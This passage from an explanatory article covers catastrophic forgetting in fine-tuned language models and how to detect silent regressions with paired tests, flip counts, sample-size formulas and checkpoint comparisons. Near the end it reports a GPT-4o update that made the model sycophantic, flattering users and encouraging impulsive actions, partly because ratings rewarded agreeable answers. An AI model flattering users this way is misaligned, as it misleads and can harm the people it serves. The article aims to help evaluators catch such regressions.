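| With web text and a stronger penalty (β = 0.01) | +0.1 | +1.5 |

Web text and the weak penalty together prevented more than four fifths of the loss in general performance without reducing the task gain. The stronger penalty prevented the rest but reduced the task gain by about two fifths. Using three or seven passages per example instead of one helped only a little more.

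Simply training the model on general text doesn't always help. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a small Llama assistant tuned on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Llama's developers had not released its pretraining data, so the researchers used text from another model's pretraining data instead. Adding ordinary training on this text made the assistant forget more than fine-tuning on Verilog alone. A KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated the forgetting. The likely reason is that ordinary training teaches the model an unfamiliar collection of text, while the penalty only keeps its predictions on that text the same. Training on plain web text had different effects in the two studies, but the penalty helped in both, so it is the safer choice.

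Mixing in a small share of other data can be enough to keep one particular skill. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025) reports that when a small model was trained only on mathematics, its score on judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 81 to 16.5 percent. When about one training example in sixteen came from the sentence task, the model scored 83.8 percent on that task and 11.7 percent on mathematics, compared with 12.0 percent after training on mathematics alone. The retained skill was the one included in the training data, although the paper describes the result as preserving general language understanding, so a company that mixes in only customer emails shouldn't expect to protect the model's coding ability.

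Mixing in general data can even improve performance on the task being trained. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, added general instruction data when training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on web navigation, which raised its accuracy on that task by up to 4.5 percent. In experiments with much smaller models, the benefit was greatest when pretraining had included little or none of the target material, as is often the case for narrow company tasks.

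There is no standard ratio of specialized to general data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) used 17 percent medical and 83 percent general data, far more general data than the mathematics experiment needed. *Finetune Once* (2025) points out that the best ratio depends on the subject, so finding it takes repeated training runs. Training on answers the model wrote itself can also limit the loss of existing abilities, though it has its own difficulties.

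### Choosing between prompting and fine-tuning

A plain instruction is the natural place to start because it leaves the weights alone and is easy to change. If it already works well, as it seems to have for leasing, fine-tuning adds little. If the model has the skill but gets the format or house style wrong, worked examples are worth trying next. Fine-tuning makes sense when errors persist after that, the instructions are stable, and the company has plenty of good answers to train on. Break-even label counts are a poor guide to this choice because they compare different models.

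Long inputs can rule out worked examples. In the docs task, the average input was about 20,100 Qwen tokens and the average answer about 3,000. One worked example and a new input would take about 43,200 tokens, more than the 40,960 that O'Neill and colleagues allowed. A model that accepts longer prompts could fit the example, but including it would more than double the length of every request.

The support task leaves more room for worked examples in the prompt. Its average input had 5,513 tokens and its average answer 167, so six examples would fit beside a new request. They would add about 34,000 tokens to each request and make the prompt seven times longer. One epoch of training on 5,000 examples processes about 28 million tokens, and LoRA training takes roughly twice as much computation per token as reading a prompt. The training would use as much computation as the extra examples in about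 1,700 requests. Four trial runs of two epochs each would raise that to about 13,000 requests. The number of requests would be higher still if the worked examples could share one set of instructions or the system could store the repeated part of the prompt. The estimate also leaves out the work of writing the training answers.

Suppose a company uses a model to answer 50,000 support requests a month and needs 90 percent of the replies to pass its test. Without fine-tuning, 65 percent pass when the prompt has a plain instruction and 78 percent pass when it has six worked examples. If the company rewrites its policies every few weeks, it should keep improving the prompt, perhaps with a stronger model, because fine-tuning could weaken the model's ability to follow the new instructions. If the policies rarely change, fine-tuning is the better choice.

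The company would then train LoRA add-ons for one or two epochs at several learning rates, with some general text and a KL penalty, and use the chosen one only for support requests. Suppose the untuned model scores 0.78 on IFEval. The add-on with the lowest validation loss passes 94 percent of the company's test but scores 0.55 on IFEval, while one trained at a lower learning rate passes 92 percent and scores 0.74. The company should choose the second, since both meet the target and the second will handle policy changes better.

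## How an evaluation can detect a silent regression

A regression stays silent when nobody compares the starting model with the tuned one on whatever got worse. A test plan should therefore list the faults that fine-tuning can cause and include a comparison that would reveal each one. Most of these comparisons only require running both models on the same inputs, saving their full answers, and looking at individual answers as well as the average score.

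### A fair baseline

A comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning can easily change more than the training. In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B sort bug reports about the Eclipse programming software into four levels of severity. Llama's macro-F1 was 0.305 with a plain instruction and 0.526 after fine-tuning on 16,000 reports. But the run without fine-tuning used the instruction-tuned checkpoint with its chat markup, while the fine-tuning started from the raw pretrained checkpoint and used plain text. The two runs also differed in serving software, weight compression, answer length limit and repetition penalty. Kanatov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the gap to fine-tuning alone.

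The parser added to the problem by recording "Minor" whenever an answer contained none of the four labels. It recorded "Minor" for the untuned Llama on 1,276 of 2,000 test reports. Nobody can tell how many of those answers contained no label, because the researchers didn't keep the raw text.

For a cleaner test, they propose starting from one checkpoint, running it under four conditions, and reporting the share of valid answers separately.

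| Condition | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | The score without training or other help |
| Plain instruction, output restricted to the four labels | How many errors came from unusable answers |
| Worked examples, output restricted | What examples add without training |
| Fine-tuned, output restricted | What training adds or takes away when the format is fixed |

Kanatov and colleagues have not run this test. It restricts the model's output, which would hide format overfitting that users would still see, so catching regressions also requires running the fine-tuned model with unrestricted output. The test suits only tasks with short answers because it leaves the model no room to write out its reasoning.

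Test items that also appear in the training data can hide a regression, because the tuned model may have memorized them. In the bug study, 8 percent of the test reports had the same text as a training report. Removing these test reports hardly changed the scores of the tuned language models, but two simpler classifiers were right on about 86 percent of the repeated reports and only 45 percent of the rest.

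The scoring code needs checking too. For an earlier master's thesis, the project's code had added one invented correct answer for every four real answers. That would turn 50 correct answers out of 100 into 75 out of 125, or 60 percent. Kanatov and colleagues could correct the scores because they still had the prediction for every report.

### Separating format from ability

On tasks such as mathematics, where restricting the output isn't practical, one can still work out how much of a drop the format could explain. Hübotter and colleagues devised a suitable calculation for the opposite purpose, to show that reinforcement learning had improved a model's reasoning as well as its answer format. They call an answer well formed if the scoring script can extract a final result from it, and accurate if it is both well formed and correct. They then assume that

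P(correct | well formed) ≥ P(correct)

which means that the model is right at least as often in its readable answers as it is overall. The left-hand side equals P(accurate) / P(well formed), so the true share of correct answers lies in the range

P(accurate) ≤ P(correct) ≤ P(accurate) / P(well formed)

For the smallest possible improvement, Hübotter and colleagues subtract the top of the starting model's range from the bottom of the trained model's range. Reversing this gives the smallest possible loss:

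loss ≥ P(accurate, starting) − P(accurate, tuned) / P(well formed, tuned)

Suppose the starting model gets 80 percent of the items right and the tuned model gets 60 percent. Assume also that the tuned model's malformed answers would be correct as often as its well-formed ones if they were formatted properly. If 70 percent of its answers are well formed, up to 0.60 / 0.70, or 86 percent, of those could be correct, so format alone could explain the drop. If 95 percent are well formed, at most 63 percent of those are correct, and at least 17 points of the drop are a real loss.

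The assumption can fail if a tuned model guesses readably on most questions but runs past the length limit on those it works out carefully, because its unreadable answers would then be correct more often than its readable ones. In the worst case, every unreadable answer is correct. If 95 percent of its answers were readable, the tuned model would then score 65 percent, still a loss of 15 points. The assumption therefore has little effect on the result when nearly all answers are readable.

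The script must also extract only what the model meant as its final answer. If it picks up some other number, it overstates the share of well-formed answers and therefore the loss. Hübotter and colleagues accept only a result inside the expected box or code block. Even a real loss by this measure may be recoverable, because the measure covers only the model's answers to this prompt.

### Answers lost and answers gained

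A model's average score can stay the same when it starts getting some items right and others wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studied image classifiers, defined a negative flip as an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the idea to language tasks and compared it to regression testing in software, where developers rerun a fixed set of cases after each change. It suggested building such a set from critical use cases.

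Both works count flips as a share of all items, while some later papers count them as a share of the items the old model got right. If the old model got 800 of 1,000 items right and the new model gets 60 of those wrong, the flip rate is 6 percent by the first definition and 7.5 percent by the second.

In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-4B for one epoch on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, the model went from right to wrong on 3.56 percent of the items and from wrong to right on 3.61 percent, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. At ten times the learning rate, training on 256 examples lowered accuracy on the trained task itself in all six combinations of model and task they tried. Any test of that task would catch the drop, but at the lower rate, average accuracy can't show that the model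 now fails items it used to get right.

Large gains can also hide many losses. In the bug study, the tuned Qwen correctly classified 748 reports it had previously got wrong, but misclassified 459 it had previously got right, about three fifths of its earlier correct answers. Most of those 459 reports were of Minor severity, where accuracy fell from 89 to 21 percent. Some of the earlier correct answers may have been unreadable output that the parser recorded as "Minor".

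McNemar's test, the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items, shows whether the losses and gains are too unequal to be chance. It uses only the items on which exactly one model is right:

statistic = (lost − gained)² / (lost + gained)

If training made no real difference, an item whose result changes is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. Suppose the number of correct answers on 1,000 items rises from 800 to 810, and 100 of the items are refund requests.

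| Items | Lost | Gained | Change in accuracy | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 60 | 70 | +1.0 points | 0.77 |
| 100 refund requests | 25 | 5 | −20.0 points | 13.3 |
| The other 900 | 35 | 65 | +3.3 points | 9.0 |

Over all items, the test finds no detectable change. The slices show a severe regression on refunds and an improvement everywhere else.

The evaluation didn't detect an overall change, but there may still have been one, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to +3.2 points. A company that can accept a 2-point drop has good evidence that the average is acceptable, but one that can accept only a 1-point drop needs more test items.

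Testing many slices produces false alarms. With ten slices in which nothing has changed, the chance that at least one statistic exceeds 3.84 is about 40 percent. Raising the threshold to 7.88 for each slice reduces that chance to about 5 percent, and the refund slice's statistic still exceeds it. The developer should choose the slices before seeing the results, or confirm a surprising result on fresh items.

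Guessing complicates the count of negative flips on multiple-choice tests. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of items lost by chance as

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

where k is the number of options. The first factor is the share of lucky guesses before training. For 1,000 four-option questions with accuracies of 80 and 81 percent, chance explains about 13 lost items. This may be far too low, because the formula treats the items a model doesn't know before and after training as unrelated. If the model still doesn't know the same items and guesses afresh each time, about 50 items would flip from right to wrong. Fresh guesses would also turn about as many wrong answers into right ones, so they hardly bias McNemar's test, which depends on the imbalance.

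### Flips between released versions

Negative flips are also common when a developer releases a new version of a model. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates above 60 percent for some updates and tasks, with more flips when the overall improvement is small. Rates are especially high for tasks such as summarization, where a continuous score registers even small changes.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined six updates of open models to see whether negative flips occur only on questions that were hard for the old model. On MMLU-Pro, the old model's confidence predicted the flips fairly well in the five updates between models of similar ability, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. On the programming test HumanEval, it was close to useless as a predictor, with an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.64, though each update had at most 17 flips there.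 A regression set should therefore include items that the starting model answers confidently as well as borderline ones.

They also tried sending the 10 percent of requests with the highest estimated risk back to the old model. This repairs some flips but also gives up some of the new model's improvements. Of the three cases they describe, only one had a clear net gain, which was 1.8 points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems. Routing therefore does not replace finding the regression before release.

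Asking each question only once can also mislead, because a model may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model every question ten times. Accuracy on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions rose from 44.9 percent with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7 percent with Qwen 3. By Cacioli's measure, 306 questions reliably improved and 254 reliably got worse, and half of these changed by at least nine answers in ten. More law questions got worse than improved, while physics, economics and psychology improved overall.

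Cacioli found that asking each question once missed 42 percent of the reliable changes between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. That figure depends on a lenient threshold, which counts a difference of two correct answers out of ten as reliable. If a model had a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly both before and after an update, its score on that question would still change by at least that much about half the time. Repeating questions is still worthwhile for a small set of critical cases, but ten attempts per question are too few to detect modest changes on individual questions.

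### How many test items

The number of items needed depends on the size of the drop and on how many answers change in either direction. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that one can write as

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ℓ + g − δ²) / δ²

where ℓ is the share of items lost, g is the share gained, and δ is the difference between them. The two constants set the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent and the chance of detecting a real change of size δ at 80 percent.

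Suppose that after fine-tuning, a model gets 7.5 percent of test items wrong that it used to get right, and 5.5 percent right that it used to get wrong, so its score drops by 2 points. Detecting that drop takes about 2,540 items. If the share of changed answers stays at 13 percent, a 5-point drop takes about 400 items and a 1-point drop about 10,200. If only about 7 percent of answers change, as in the experiment with 256 medical questions, a 2-point drop takes about 1,400 items. A test with 1,000 items can reliably detect only drops of about 3.2 points or more when 13 percent of answers change.

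Keeping the answers paired makes these numbers manageable. Comparing only the two averages, 80 and 78 percent, would require about 6,500 items to detect the same 2-point drop. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired analysis whenever practical. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warns that a badly underpowered experiment can't provide useful evidence of a small improvement. The same is true of a small loss.

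Many published comparisons of models use too few questions for the gaps they report. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard. All seven gaps of 2 points or less were too small to detect reliably with the number of questions used, and all 23 gaps above 5 points were large enough. One gap of 0.46 points, measured on 10,042 questions, was significant by one version of McNemar's test (p = 0.049) but not by another (p = 0.054).

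Related items contain less information than independent ones. To allow for this, one multiplies the required number of items by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the average number of items in a group and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the changes are within a group. If a company writes five test questions about each customer ticket and the ICC is 0.2, the 2,540 items become about 4,570. The effect can be much larger. For two neighbouring models on an MMLU-Pro ranking, grouping the questions by subject raised the requirement from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains.

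### How many training runs

A company that plans to release a tuned model has to test that exact model, and results from other training runs can't replace this. But to find out whether a dataset or a set of training settings causes regressions, the company needs several runs with different random seeds.

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B twice on 1,024 examples of a task about the stance of Chinese texts. At one learning rate, accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points, with a standard error of 5.1 points. Because there were only two runs, one must have improved the model and the other made it worse. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports similar instability on established language tasks. Over five seeds, the variance in accuracy on a version of RTE was 18.22, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

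The uncertainty from training and the uncertainty from the test items add up roughly as

standard error² = s² / R + v / N

where s is the standard deviation between runs, R is the number of runs, v is the variance of the change per item, and N is the number of items. Suppose s is 1.5 points and the test has 2,540 items, of which 13 percent change. With one run, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so a 2-point drop says little about the recipe. With five runs, it is about 1.0 points, and the drop is only just detectable. Adding test items can't compensate for a lack of runs.

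### Checks beyond the headline score

Each of the other kinds of damage needs its own test, run on both models with the same settings.

| Possible fault | What to run | Sign of a regression |
|---|---|---|
| Worse on unfamiliar inputs | The same task with data from another source, period or group of customers | Losses outnumber gains there, even if the trained source improves |
| Loss of other skills | A fixed set of general tests, including instruction following | Any single test drops by more than the company accepts |
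| Dependence on wording | Several rewordings of the instruction, none used in training | A lower average or a much lower worst score |
| Overconfidence | Confidence for every answer | More wrong answers above the threshold for automatic release |
| Weaker safeguards | Harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous | More harmful answers or more needless refusals |

An average over general tests can hide a collapse on one of them. After training on the Chinese stance task at a moderate learning rate, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 9.7 points on that task and lost an average of 3.0 on four others, but it had lost 19.6 on the worst of the four. *InstructReplay* (2026) avoids this by reporting the largest single decline alongside

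F = (1/5) Σ max(0, score before − score after)

summed over five general tests. Gains count as zero in this measure, so they can't cancel losses. The drawback is that noise alone makes F positive. If nothing has changed and each difference has a standard error of 2 points, F averages about 0.8. Where the model samples its answers at random, running the starting model twice gives a rough idea of how large F can be without any training.

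Expected calibration error can't replace the count of wrong answers above the threshold, and that count should include unfamiliar inputs.

Safety scores vary, so safety tests need several answers per request. Often only a few results change, which makes an exact version of McNemar's test safer. If eight requests change from refused to answered and one changes the other way, the ordinary test gives a statistic of 5.4 and a p-value of about 0.02, while the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04. Even if the p-value were higher, eight newly answered requests for dangerous help could justify stopping a release.

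Once a test finds a loss, a recovery test can help a developer decide how to repair the model. A successful recovery doesn't make the tuned model acceptable as it stands, because users will get the version that fails.

### Testing checkpoints during training

Evaluators can save perhaps five to ten checkpoints during training and run a smaller version of the test plan on each to see when performance starts to drop and whether it recovers. Validation loss alone may not reveal either.

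Tracking individual items can also reveal changes that a flat average hides. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes a vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of once-solved items it currently got wrong kept rising. When training returned to items the model had previously solved on every attempt, 21 percent of the 1,275 reviews included at least one wrong answer. Chance could explain much of this, because a model with a steady 98.5 percent chance of solving an item would also fail at least once in about 21 percent of sets of 16 attempts.

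Comparing the final model with the best earlier checkpoint can also show a loss that didn't happen. Suppose a model always has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem, and a developer estimates this chance at ten checkpoints with 16 attempts each. The highest estimate will average about 69 percent, so the final checkpoint will appear to have lost about 19 points. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) corrects for this by cross-fitting. It randomly splits the 160 answers per problem in half, uses one half to find the best checkpoint and the other to measure the loss, and averages the result over 100 such splits. According to the paper, this method may underestimate real forgetting, so a loss that remains is strong evidence of it.

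The same precaution applies to choosing which checkpoint to release. A developer can use one set of items to choose the checkpoint and run the final comparison on another set that the team has not used for any earlier decision.

### Regressions that reached users

Even a broad evaluation can miss a regression that nobody thought to test for. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well on the company's standard tests, and a trial with a small number of users suggested they liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing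 the update on April 28.

This was a large update that included reinforcement learning, so it isn't an example of light fine-tuning, but it shows how a measure used to accept a model can have the same fault it is meant to detect. One new training signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trial also relied on what users liked. OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. Testing each change separately would miss such an effect.

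A company can also introduce a regression without any training. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed its programming tool Claude Code to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and set a tighter limit on text between tool calls. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of internal testing found no regression. After users complained, the company removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after release.

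The same investigation found a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Tests that always start a new session can't trigger this kind of bug. The two problems and a third change affected different users at different times, so the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

A model's ability to correct itself can also hide damage. Anthropic explained that its evaluations missed the decline caused by an earlier set of faults in the systems that run its models, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A test that scores only an agent's final result would miss extra errors that the agent corrects along the way, so it helps to record failed steps, retries and the total length of the work as well.

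Rare faults are the hardest to find. If a fault occurs in 1 percent of answers, a test of 300 answers has about a 5 percent chance of containing no examples of it. At a million requests a month, the same fault would affect 10,000 answers. The company can find some of these faults by releasing the tuned model to a small share of users first and comparing their corrections and complaints with those of users still on the starting model. Users can't report mistakes they don't recognize, though, so someone also has to check a random sample of real answers by hand. If the company trained a LoRA add-on, it can undo a bad release by switching the add-on off, provided it has kept the starting model and the old prompt.
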